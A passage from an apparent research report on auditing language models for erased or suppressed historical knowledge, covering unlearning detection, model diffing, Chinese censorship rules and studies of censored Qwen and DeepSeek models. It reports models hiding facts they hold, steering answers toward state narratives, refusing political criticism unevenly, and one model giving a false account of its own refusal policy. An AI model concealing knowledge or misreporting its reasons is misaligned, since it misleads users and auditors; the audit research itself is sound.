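The simplest way to compare two language models is to ask both the same questions and see where the answers got worse. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, did this for four unlearning methods, looking for harmless knowledge lost by accident. They wrote questions around keywords from the forget set and trained another model to find more on broader subjects. The altered models' answers received the lowest possible grade on up to 75.2% of the first group and 98.7% of the second, although the original model could answer these questions.

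Ko and colleagues had kept only the broader questions that produced the worst answers during the search, so the 98.7% doesn't mean that the models had lost nearly everything. It still shows that an auditor who looks hard for differences can find many that nobody intended, and must then work out which difference was the target. Ko and colleagues could tell the target from the unintended differences because they had the forget set.

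Other methods look at the scores behind the answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the old and new models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each token $v$ after each piece of text $x$,

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{new}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{old}}(x).$$

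The researchers record the tokens whose scores rose most at each position and count which ones recur. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes gives higher scores to baking words even in unrelated text. On a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are graded, the method found words related to about a third of them, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). The choice of text mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor looking for an erased event should presumably include text in the language of the country where it happened.

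Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use a similar difference to generate text. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, picks each new token $t$ using

$$\log p(t) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{new}}(t) - \beta \log p_{\text{old}}(t) + \text{constant},$$

where a larger $\beta$ exaggerates whatever the new model says more readily than the old one. They start from almost nothing, such as the word "The", and let the model continue. They tried this on 20 pairs of models, covering five sets of implanted false facts. In 16 pairs the recovered description earned an average grade of at least 4 out of 5, and a 4 required at least two specific details, such as names or numbers.

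The generated text also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who doesn't exist. The language model that wrote the training documents had used her as its expert on subjects from drug approval to Roman concrete. If a government trained a model on articles blaming tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, these methods might recover the story and any experts invented to support it. The methods are therefore promising for detecting narrative steering, which adds content to the model.

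Neither team tested its method on unlearning. Kocher and colleagues count only tokens whose scores rose, so their method ignores falling scores, the most direct sign of a removal. Their closest case to unlearning is a model trained never to say a secret word. When the word was "smile", the scores of "selfies" and "photos" rose. But that model had also learned to play a guessing game about the word, so the rise may come from the game rather than the suppression.

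An auditor could easily reverse the comparison to exaggerate what the *old* model says more readily. With $\beta = 1$, each continuation then gets a weight of $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$. Take a sentence about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, with invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Old model | New model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a release from a military facility | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
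| tainted meat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The reversed method favours the suppressed answer by twenty to one, but the sentence already mentions Sverdlovsk. A model recently trained on cakes tends to bring them up anywhere, whereas a model that has lost its knowledge of one outbreak may behave differently only when that outbreak comes up. The original model is very unlikely to continue "The" with an account of Sverdlovsk, so removals are probably much harder to find this way than additions, though someone should try it.

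### What access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* | Text answers, and questions the model was meant to keep answering | Removals |
| Rager and colleagues | Text answers, and the ability to write the start of the model's reply | Trained refusals |
| Ko and colleagues | Text answers from both versions, and the forget set | Removals |
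| Deng and colleagues | Weights of both versions, and a word list that includes the target | Removals, in image and video models |
| Laria and colleagues | Weights of both versions | Removals and additions, in image models |
| Kocher and colleagues | Token scores from both versions | Additions, and one model with a forbidden word |
| Brzozowski and colleagues | Token scores from both versions | Additions |

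An outsider testing a closed chat service usually has only its text answers, and so can look only for refusals. Open-weight models allow more tests, particularly when a company has altered another developer's public model, because the auditor can download both versions. Some developers also publish copies saved during training. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) used several such copies of OLMo 2, the earliest saved after 500 billion of roughly 4 trillion training tokens.

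### Knowledge filtered out before training

Suppose a developer collects a body of text $D$ and drops the set $E$ of all documents about a massacre before training begins. A second developer collects text in the same way, but its web crawler happens to miss the documents in $E$. Both train on $D \setminus E$. If they use the same settings, their models come from the same probability distribution, so for any test $T$ that examines only the model,

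$$\Pr[T(M_{\text{filtered}}) = \text{"removed"}] = \Pr[T(M_{\text{missed}}) = \text{"removed"}].$$

A test that flags the first developer 90% of the time will also flag the second developer, who removed nothing, 90% of the time, and better access to the weights doesn't change this.

A filtered model has none of the traces described so far. It has no reason to refuse, no saved copy ever contained the knowledge, and there is no change in the weights to examine. The probability of the right answer was never pushed down, as it was in the unlearned models that Kaleem tested, and the model should learn about the event at the normal speed.

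A filter will drop some documents it wasn't meant to, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did, and these mistakes could reveal which subject it targeted. If a censor's filter drops every document that contains a commander's surname, the model may also know unusually little about a footballer with the same surname. An auditor might notice this pattern, but would probably have to suspect first that the filter targeted the commander.

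Comparing the model with others is a better starting point. If several models of similar size have learned about the massacre and one hasn't, documents about it were available and a model of that size can learn from them. The comparison doesn't show whether that one model's training data was filtered or just different. If none of the models has learned about the massacre, that doesn't rule out removal, because developers may use the same public datasets and inherit the same gap.

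The strongest evidence is the record of the training data, ideally including what the developer dropped and why. Even without a list of dropped documents, an auditor who can search the final training text can compare it with an independent archive. Suppose the training text contains 20% of a newspaper's articles, apparently chosen at random, but none of its 50 articles about the massacre. The probability of that happening by chance is

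$$0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014,$$

or about one in 70,000. The real odds would be less extreme, because articles on one subject often sit in the same part of a website and a crawler may miss them together. It would still be good evidence of a filter, though not of the motive for it. The comparison also depends on the archive being complete. If a government had the articles deleted before anyone copied them, neither the training text nor the archive would contain them.

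### The cost of revealing removals

A test that reveals the erasure of a massacre can also identify a person who asked for privacy. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. The assistant may never state the link, but an unusual refusal when somebody asks about that patient and treatment reveals it. Deng and colleagues make a similar point about image models. Anyone with the original model can already make pictures of the people whose likenesses the provider later erased, but they don't already know which people the provider chose to protect.

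The risk of revealing what a safety removal targeted depends on how specific the target is. It is already public knowledge that developers try to remove knowledge of biological weapons, so confirming this doesn't help an attacker. But if the tool revealed that a biosecurity team had removed one obscure laboratory technique, an attacker would learn which technique the experts feared and where to concentrate efforts to recover the removed knowledge.

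*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* proposes that developers aim for models whose answers don't reveal what they have unlearned. This would protect the patient, but a censor could also use it to hide the massacre. Making refusals vaguer or more frequent isn't an adequate defence, because the search still works with some noise and a model that refuses too much becomes less useful. Developers could instead disclose their forget sets in confidence to an outside auditor, which would keep the patient's name private. But independent searches are still needed when the developer is under suspicion.

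## Political history in deployed models: what studies have found

Chinese models are the easiest place to look for historical erasure in practice. China's government requires companies to control what their AI services say about politics, and outsiders know roughly which events it objects to, such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Several of these companies also publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run many of the models on their own machines. Some researchers have also looked for traces of state influence in American models, whose developers have no such legal duty.

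### China's rules for AI services

China's main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, the measures require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and forbid content that may harm national security or that other laws prohibit. Separate rules on synthetic media require companies to file their algorithms with the internet regulator and explain how they monitor content. The authorities enforce these duties, and in July 2023 they reportedly ordered two AI sites to shut down for not meeting the legal requirements.

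The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns the duties into tests. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, it applies to services in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and largely repeats a technical document from February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an unofficial English copy of the 2024 document, covers the training data, the model and the safety measures around it.

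Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarises the standard, lists the pass marks. Each provider keeps one bank of questions that its service should refuse and another of legitimate questions that it should answer:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 285 refusals (95%) |
| Should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 15 refusals (5%) |

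Providers must also maintain a list of keywords covering 17 kinds of risk, update it every week, and keep checking the service with questions on 31 kinds of risk.

The regulators describe all this as safety. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that an October 2023 draft listed content that violates socialist values alongside content that is discriminatory or infringes other people's rights. Most governments would share some of these aims, and the regulators don't give hiding the past as a reason. But the pass marks depend only on the number of refusals. If a provider includes a question about a massacre among those its model should refuse, each refusal raises its score as much as a refusal to write racist abuse.

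The limit on unnecessary refusals may also have the side effect of giving companies a reason to train their models to give approved answers, because their services can't refuse too often or produce forbidden content. This is only a guess about incentives, since the pass marks don't require false answers.

### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues studied how five Chinese services block content: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each one 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated the set five times. They also recorded the traffic between each service and their browser. The traffic usually let them distinguish a filter from the model's own refusal, because a filter sends an error code or cuts off an answer the model has already started.

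| Service | Questions that a filter blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

Some filters act on a question before it reaches the model, and these are very consistent. Every service except Baidu-Chat blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage, in both simplified and traditional Chinese. A factual answer wouldn't materially help anyone cause mass harm, so the usual justification for removing hazardous biological knowledge doesn't apply.

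Other filters act inconsistently on the answer while the model is writing it. They blocked 349 questions at least once but only 29 in all five trials. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. DeepSeek and Qwen typically sent the browser nearly the whole answer before withdrawing it. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

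A withdrawn answer shows that the system had the information, but it is weaker evidence that the model's weights contained it, because the researchers had left web search on. The searches sometimes returned pages from Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which people in mainland China can't normally open, so the answer may have come from there.

The models' own training also affected some answers. DeepSeek sometimes refused to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a famine in China around 1960. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost the post of foreign minister, one of its five answers called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned "lifestyle issues" and reports of an affair. A person who asked only once might have received the false account with no sign that the model usually gave a different one.

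Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add filters because training is too unreliable to satisfy a strict legal requirement. Users often can't tell whether a filter or the model's training prevented an answer. When a filter blocks a question in DeepSeek, the result looks like an ordinary refusal, and only the network traffic shows the difference. The services have changed since early 2025, so the counts may be out of date, but the distinction still matters for audits because the published weights don't include the filters.

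### Facts that censored models still hold

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested what information the weights of censored models still contain. They worked mainly with two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. They kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, using ten for tuning and the other 90 for testing.

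To compile a list of facts, the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and another model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. They then counted how many of these each Qwen model stated, and how many it contradicted, over ten answers to each question.

In ordinary use, the smaller model stated 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on general examples of honest behaviour, it stated 73%. The examples were unrelated to the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the weights.

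Two simpler approaches also made answers more truthful. One had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and the other put examples of earlier truthful answers in the prompt. Even unrelated chat in the prompt helped, which suggests that these approaches work mostly by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. They also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. No approach eliminated the false answers.

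The models could also often recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model's answer as if another system had written it, the model judged its accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that had lost the facts should do much worse at this.

This is strong evidence of suppression for the questions in the test, but it can't show that the models still have all their knowledge of these topics. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused. A model that sometimes answers a question correctly still has the knowledge. Suppose a developer suppressed knowledge of 90 events and deleted knowledge of ten others. A test that used only questions with at least one true answer would include none of the ten, and would make it look as if everything had survived.

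The fine-tuned model stated about 73% of the facts on contested events, but this result doesn't explain why it left out the other 27%. The smaller model may never have learned them, the fine-tuning may have failed to bring them out, or somebody may have removed them. It would help to test the model on pairs of questions alike in form and difficulty, one about a contested event and one about an uncontested event. If the model also stated about 73% of the facts on uncontested events, the omissions would probably reflect the limits of a small model. If it stated 95%, the lower rate on contested events would need another explanation.

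Casademunt and colleagues cite two other audits of DeepSeek-R1 that also suggest suppression. Naseh and colleagues found that the model refused mostly for political rather than safety reasons. Qiu and colleagues found that its final answers often omitted or altered sensitive material that had appeared in its written reasoning.

### Fewer refusals, more steering

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used matched questions that paired the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio, and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Frank tested nine open-weight models, eight from Chinese laboratories and one from Microsoft.

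A Gemini model graded the answers for narrative steering. A score of 1 meant a neutral account, and a 5 meant that the answer repeated Communist Party talking points and denied established facts. All nine models scored about 1 on the Western events. On 16 provocative questions about China, in Chinese, the Qwen family did much worse:

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average steering score of the other answers |
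|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to zero between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so counting only refusals would make the newer models look less censored.

The drop in refusals is probably real, despite the small number of questions. If the four refusals had fallen at random among the 48 answers from the last three models, the chance of Qwen3-8B getting all four would be

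$$\binom{16}{4}\Big/\binom{48}{4} = \frac{1{,}820}{194{,}580} \approx 0.9\%.$$

But refusals had risen before they fell, and Frank warns that four models from one company don't establish a general trend. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were also short, formulaic official statements that the grader considered close to refusals.

The rise in steering is less certain, because Qwen2.5 was already near the top of the scale and the grader was unreliable on fine distinctions. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of them. Nobody has checked the perfect scores against human judgment.

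Human reviewers read another set of Chinese answers and agreed fairly well on which were propaganda. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and in 78% of those from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. About a third of the DeepSeek answers also contained factual errors. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time and produced no propaganda, so being made in China evidently doesn't determine how a model treats these subjects.

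The language of the question can matter as much as the model. GLM-Z1, also from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions about China, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese. This is better evidence of suppression than any measurement inside the model, because the same weights produced the correct account in English.

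Frank also screened 46 models with the English questions and got usable results from 38. Four censored the questions about China much more often than the matched Western ones. Three of them were Chinese: Baidu's ERNIE, Qwen3-8B and a model from the delivery company Meituan. The fourth was Amazon's Nova. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be the cause but didn't test this. The gap was no more than ten percentage points for 29 models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

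An earlier version of the screen, with only eight questions, was badly misleading. It gave Moonshot's Kimi-K2 a gap of 88 points, which fell to nine with 32 questions. A nine-point gap in English doesn't show that the model is uncensored, since the earlier Moonshot model that CAISI tested was censored mainly in Chinese.

### Why perfect probe accuracy proved little

Frank trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish politically sensitive questions about China from ordinary ones. It was 100% accurate in all nine models, at every layer Frank examined. This does not prove that the models have a special detector for forbidden subjects, because a probe that distinguished questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100%, and so did one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

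The reason is that the probe had far more adjustable numbers than examples. Put the activations in a table $X$ with one row for each of the 48 questions and one column for each activation, 4,096 in the case of Qwen3-8B. Let $y$ be the list of 48 labels. The probe looks for a list of weights $w$ such that

$$Xw = y.$$

These are 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so an exact solution exists for every possible $y$ unless some rows are combinations of others. A probe can therefore perfectly fit any of the $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) ways to divide the questions into two groups.

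A better test is to train the probe on five topics and try it on a sixth. Frank tested eight models this way, and accuracy ranged from 92% to 100%. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy was around 50%, the level expected from guessing. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in a way that carries over from one topic to another.

However, this doesn't show that the models know what happened. A model can recognise from the wording that a question about Tiananmen Square is sensitive even if someone has removed every fact about June 1989 from it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 98%, and nobody suggests that Microsoft trained it to protect the Communist Party. The Probe of Internal Recognition is more relevant to history because it tests whether a model identifies the right answer, not just the subject of the question.

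### A model that answered "Pearl Harbor"

Frank then tried to remove the political signal. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $\hat v$ the direction, scaled to length 1, in which sensitive questions differ from ordinary ones. The intervention replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the signal exactly. Frank used larger values on Qwen3-8B, where most refusals persisted at $\alpha = 2$ and stopped at $\alpha = 8$. The strength of the signal after the intervention is

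$$h'\cdot\hat v = (1-\alpha)(h\cdot\hat v),$$

so at $\alpha = 8$ it is −7 times the original. That is a hard push in the opposite direction rather than a removal.

The intervention stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, but the model gave wrong answers. It put Pearl Harbor in place of the Tiananmen killings, and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when the Communist Party invited criticism. Across 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate.

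Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its facts about these events together with the political signal, so nobody can remove one without the other. A comparison partly supports this. When Frank intervened on the model's signal for harmful requests, none of the 48 answers described a wrong event, although nearly as many were garbled as in the political intervention. General damage to the model therefore doesn't explain the mention of Pearl Harbor. But pushing the model strongly away from anything that resembles a sensitive event in China might explain it, and that would reveal little about where the facts are stored.

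The intervention itself caused the altered model's wrong answers, but an auditor who saw only that model could easily conclude, wrongly, that somebody had deleted its knowledge of Tiananmen.

The same treatment produced no wrong events in GLM-4, the small DeepSeek model or Phi-4-mini. Frank says that most models answer the question once the censorship signal is gone. The human-coded results support this only weakly, since 17 of 32 answers were accurate after the intervention, compared with 15 of 32 before it. The models had refused fairly rarely, so there was little censorship for the intervention to remove.

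### State media in the training data

A model can also give a government's version of events because much of its training text does. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*.

Researchers collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

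Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of this text.

Commercial models had apparently trained on state media too. When the researchers gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of a distinctive phrase from these sources, the models completed it word for word between 3% and almost 10% of the time.

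To test the effect on answers, the researchers continued training copies of Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text. They trained some copies on government-scripted articles, some on other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects, and some on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a similar but weaker effect. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer described China as a democracy.

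The pattern also appeared in commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, after translation into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Another study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language.

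Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have a more innocent explanation. For example, people who write in a country's language may like their country more than foreigners do. The experiment with Llama 2 is the best evidence against such explanations, because scripted articles had a larger effect than other articles about the same events. But the researchers don't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

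All six studies concern state media and how favourable answers are, and none measures whether a model has learned about a particular event. A model can have learned exactly what happened in June 1989 and still describe the government favourably. The findings do suggest how an official account might displace the facts. If scripted articles supply a quarter of the text about a leader, they may supply nearly all of the text about an obscure killing that the leader ordered. The model would then learn the official account as the truth, and a test of concealment would find nothing because the model would not be hiding anything.

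The studies also don't show that any government meant to influence a model. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), they also wrote that they had found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to change what chatbots say. Officials scripted the articles to influence newspaper readers, and developers later collected them along with other web text. A government that has read the *Nature* paper might now influence models on purpose, as the researchers fear.

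### Models that won't criticise some governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions on what people may post on Meta's platforms, tested ten models from six companies. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers prompted the models in English, from Australia, with the hosting companies' optional content filters switched off.

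Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The gap varied a lot between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
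| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Chinese regulation can't be the main cause of the gaps, because some American models had gaps as large as DeepSeek's. The gaps could have come from training text that treats criticism of the Thai king as a crime, or from a developer's wish not to endanger protesters. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause.

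The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable and may mislead users because they sound plausible. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying that it doesn't do this for any political figure in any country, but it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia.

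A model's refusal to criticise a political leader also isn't evidence that it lacks historical knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but when the researchers asked it whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it mentioned human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet.

### Models built from Chinese models

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, by training its published weights further or by distillation, which means training the new model on the existing model's answers. The new model may inherit any censorship in the original, but the evidence suggests that this happens unevenly.

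Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's answers. They dropped it because it produced falsehoods about the sensitive topics much less often than R1 did, and they suggest this may be because the original Llama was uncensored. The small DeepSeek model in Frank's study was also distilled, yet 78% of its answers in Chinese contained propaganda. The two studies used different questions and measures, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differed.

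Censorship can also spread through ordinary training examples. When Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on a standard set of chat examples, its answers on the sensitive topics became more truthful. When they kept the same questions but used answers written by a DeepSeek model, its answers became less truthful. A company that uses a censored model to write training data could therefore make its own model less truthful about Chinese history, even if the data never mentions China.

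Efforts to remove inherited censorship can also fail, as Rager and colleagues found with the compressed copy of Perplexity's model. The compression may have undone some of Perplexity's work, so developers should repeat the tests on the version people will use.

If knowledge of an event is only suppressed in the original model, another developer can bring it back through ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps by accident. If the knowledge has been deleted, every model built from those weights will lack it until someone trains that model on documents about the event.

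### Whether any documented case is a deletion

None of these studies documents the deletion of a historical event from a model's weights. The Chinese services block questions and withdraw answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. The open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models suppress many facts that remain in their weights, and their answers often steer the reader towards an official account. Waight and colleagues measured an effect of skewed training data. The Oversight Board found uneven refusals with no known cause.

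The research was much more likely to find suppression than deletion, however. Researchers demonstrate suppression by getting the truth out of a model, which only works if the knowledge survived. When nothing comes out, they can't easily tell whether somebody removed the knowledge or the model never learned it. The lack of a documented deletion is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

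Companies have little need for deletion, which is a better reason to doubt that it is common. The pass marks in the Chinese standard apply to a service's answers, and a filter can produce the required refusals. Removing knowledge from the weights is harder, can damage the model, and earns no higher score on the refusal test.

If political history is deleted, the deletion most likely happens in the training data. The October 2023 draft barred companies from training on data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful, and a company that followed such a rule might drop most reports of a forbidden event. China has since issued a separate standard on training data. The Standardization Administration of China's draft of that standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, is public, but the Georgetown University centre that translated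 the draft had found no public copy of the final text.

Any such filtering didn't remove everything about Tiananmen or Xinjiang from the models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. But the researchers deliberately chose well-known topics, and these are among the most widely reported events in recent Chinese history. Rare facts are easier to remove and to filter out. A much better test would use an obscure event, such as a land dispute in which police shot six villagers and which two local papers covered. Nobody seems to have tested models on such an event.

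A developer might not have to remove anything in such a case. Waight and colleagues point out that censorship also takes critical writing off the web, where developers collect their training text, so even companies unaware of the dispute could train models without that writing.

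## How states have destroyed records, and how it was discovered

Nobody has yet documented the deletion of a historical event from a language model, but governments have destroyed paper records many times, and investigators have sometimes recovered the orders. These cases can show an auditor what traces a concealed removal tends to leave. They probably make concealment look clumsier than it is, because a government that left no traces would not appear in an inquiry report.

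### British colonial files

When a British colony became independent, officials had to decide which papers to destroy, which to leave for the new government and which to send to London. *The Migrated Archives* (Cary 2011), an internal review for the Foreign Office, reproduces the rule that the Colonial Office sent out in May 1961. Officials were to hold back papers that might embarrass Britain, another government, police officers, soldiers, public servants or informers, compromise intelligence sources, or be used "unethically" by ministers in the new government. Part of this was reasonable, since an informer whose name became known could be in serious danger, but the rule listed the British government's own embarrassment first.

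*Britain destroyed records of colonial crimes* (Cobain, Bowcott and Norton-Taylor, 2012) quotes surviving instructions for destroying colonial records without anyone noticing. Officials stamped sensitive files with a red W, for "watch", and kept them apart from the files that the colony's new government would inherit. If they took a single watch file out of a group, they were to put a dummy file in its place. They could burn papers as long as they broke up the ashes, or sink them far out at sea in weighted crates.

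Most of the files that Britain shipped home from Kenya concerned the Emergency of 1952 to 1960, when the colonial government detained at least 70,000 people without trial on suspicion of supporting the Mau Mau rebellion. In 1959, guards at the Hola camp killed eleven detainees. The Conversation's *The shameful truth about British colonial abuse* recounts that officials first blamed contaminated water, much as Soviet officials later blamed tainted meat in Sverdlovsk. An inquest found that the men had died from violence.

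Cary put the number of surviving files from all the colonies at about 8,800. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the collection, *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, now lists 19,957 files and volumes, including some records of the destruction itself. When Kenya asked for its papers in 1967, the Foreign Office refused, and internal notes show that officials knew what the files were about. Over the following decades, staff largely forgot this and came to think of the files as administrative leftovers.

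In 2006 the law firm Leigh Day, acting for Kenyans who said the colonial authorities had tortured them, asked about papers the government was still withholding. A records officer replied that, as far as the office could see, everything had gone to the National Archives. The Foreign Office wrote to the law firm that this was what "our records indicate", and the government's solicitors later wrote, without qualification, that all the information was in the public domain. In fact, 294 boxes of files from Kenya were at Hanslope Park, a government site near Milton Keynes.

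The following year, the National Archives told the Foreign Office that it could destroy the whole collection, on the assumption that London already had copies of anything important. An employee who regularly consulted the files objected that they contained a lot of information the National Archives lacked, and the Foreign Office did not destroy them.

In December 2010 the historian David Anderson told the court that the government was withholding about 1,500 files in 300 boxes. The figures came from a 1981 Foreign Office chronology that had since become public. Staff at Hanslope Park immediately recognised the description. They also found two missing files, about the destruction and preservation of papers before independence, on top of the collection's file lists.

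Cary blamed weak management and confusion about who owned the files, and accepted that the officer who gave the 2006 assurance had not meant to withhold anything. McCombe (2012), the High Court judge in *Mutua & Ors v FCO*, found that the British government had tried scrupulously to disclose documents during the case, but also found good evidence that the governments in Nairobi and London had tried to limit inquiries into abuse in the camps during the Emergency. By the time he ruled, the British government no longer disputed that the colonial administration had tortured the three surviving claimants.

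It is less clear how much the removal had hidden. The Conversation's *It makes a good story* notes that historians had described the repression years earlier, partly from files in the National Archives. A 1957 memo in which Kenya's attorney-general authorised violence against detainees had been open to the public there since the 1980s. Anderson told the court that the Hanslope Park files gave a clearer view of the abuses and what senior officials knew about them. These accounts can both be right, but they don't establish what was in the files that officials burned.

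By contrast, Hurst (2025), in *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past*, found no evidence of mass destruction of records in Hong Kong before Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. Britain kept about 88,000 files, most of them copies, and left nearly all the originals to the new government. But it still keeps its copies closed and agreed to consult Beijing before publishing any. Like suppressed knowledge in a model, these records still exist, but almost nobody can use them.

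### South African security records

The apartheid government destroyed security records on a huge scale while it was negotiating its way out of power. The main account is *The Destruction of Records*, part of the final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights abuses under apartheid. The headquarters of the National Intelligence Service alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months of 1993, some of it in an industrial furnace in Pretoria. The police Security Branch had begun destroying its operational files in 1992, along with papers it had confiscated from opponents of apartheid. The commission thought the confiscated papers might have been the country's richest record of the struggle.

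The Security Branch's instruction was apparently spoken, and the commission never established exactly who gave it. Other orders are easier to trace. In June 1993 the cabinet approved guidelines that let department heads destroy "state sensitive" documents. The next month Johan Mostert, a senior security official, sent departments a circular recommending that they destroy most classified papers they had received from elsewhere.

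The commission concluded that the main aim of the destruction was to keep the records from the next government. The officials responsible said they were protecting intelligence sources and legitimate security interests, and the cabinet guidelines stated that the purpose was not to shield anyone from "mere political embarrassment". But internal guidelines at the intelligence service classed information as sensitive if it could embarrass the service, the government or a public figure, or show that the service had violated people's rights.

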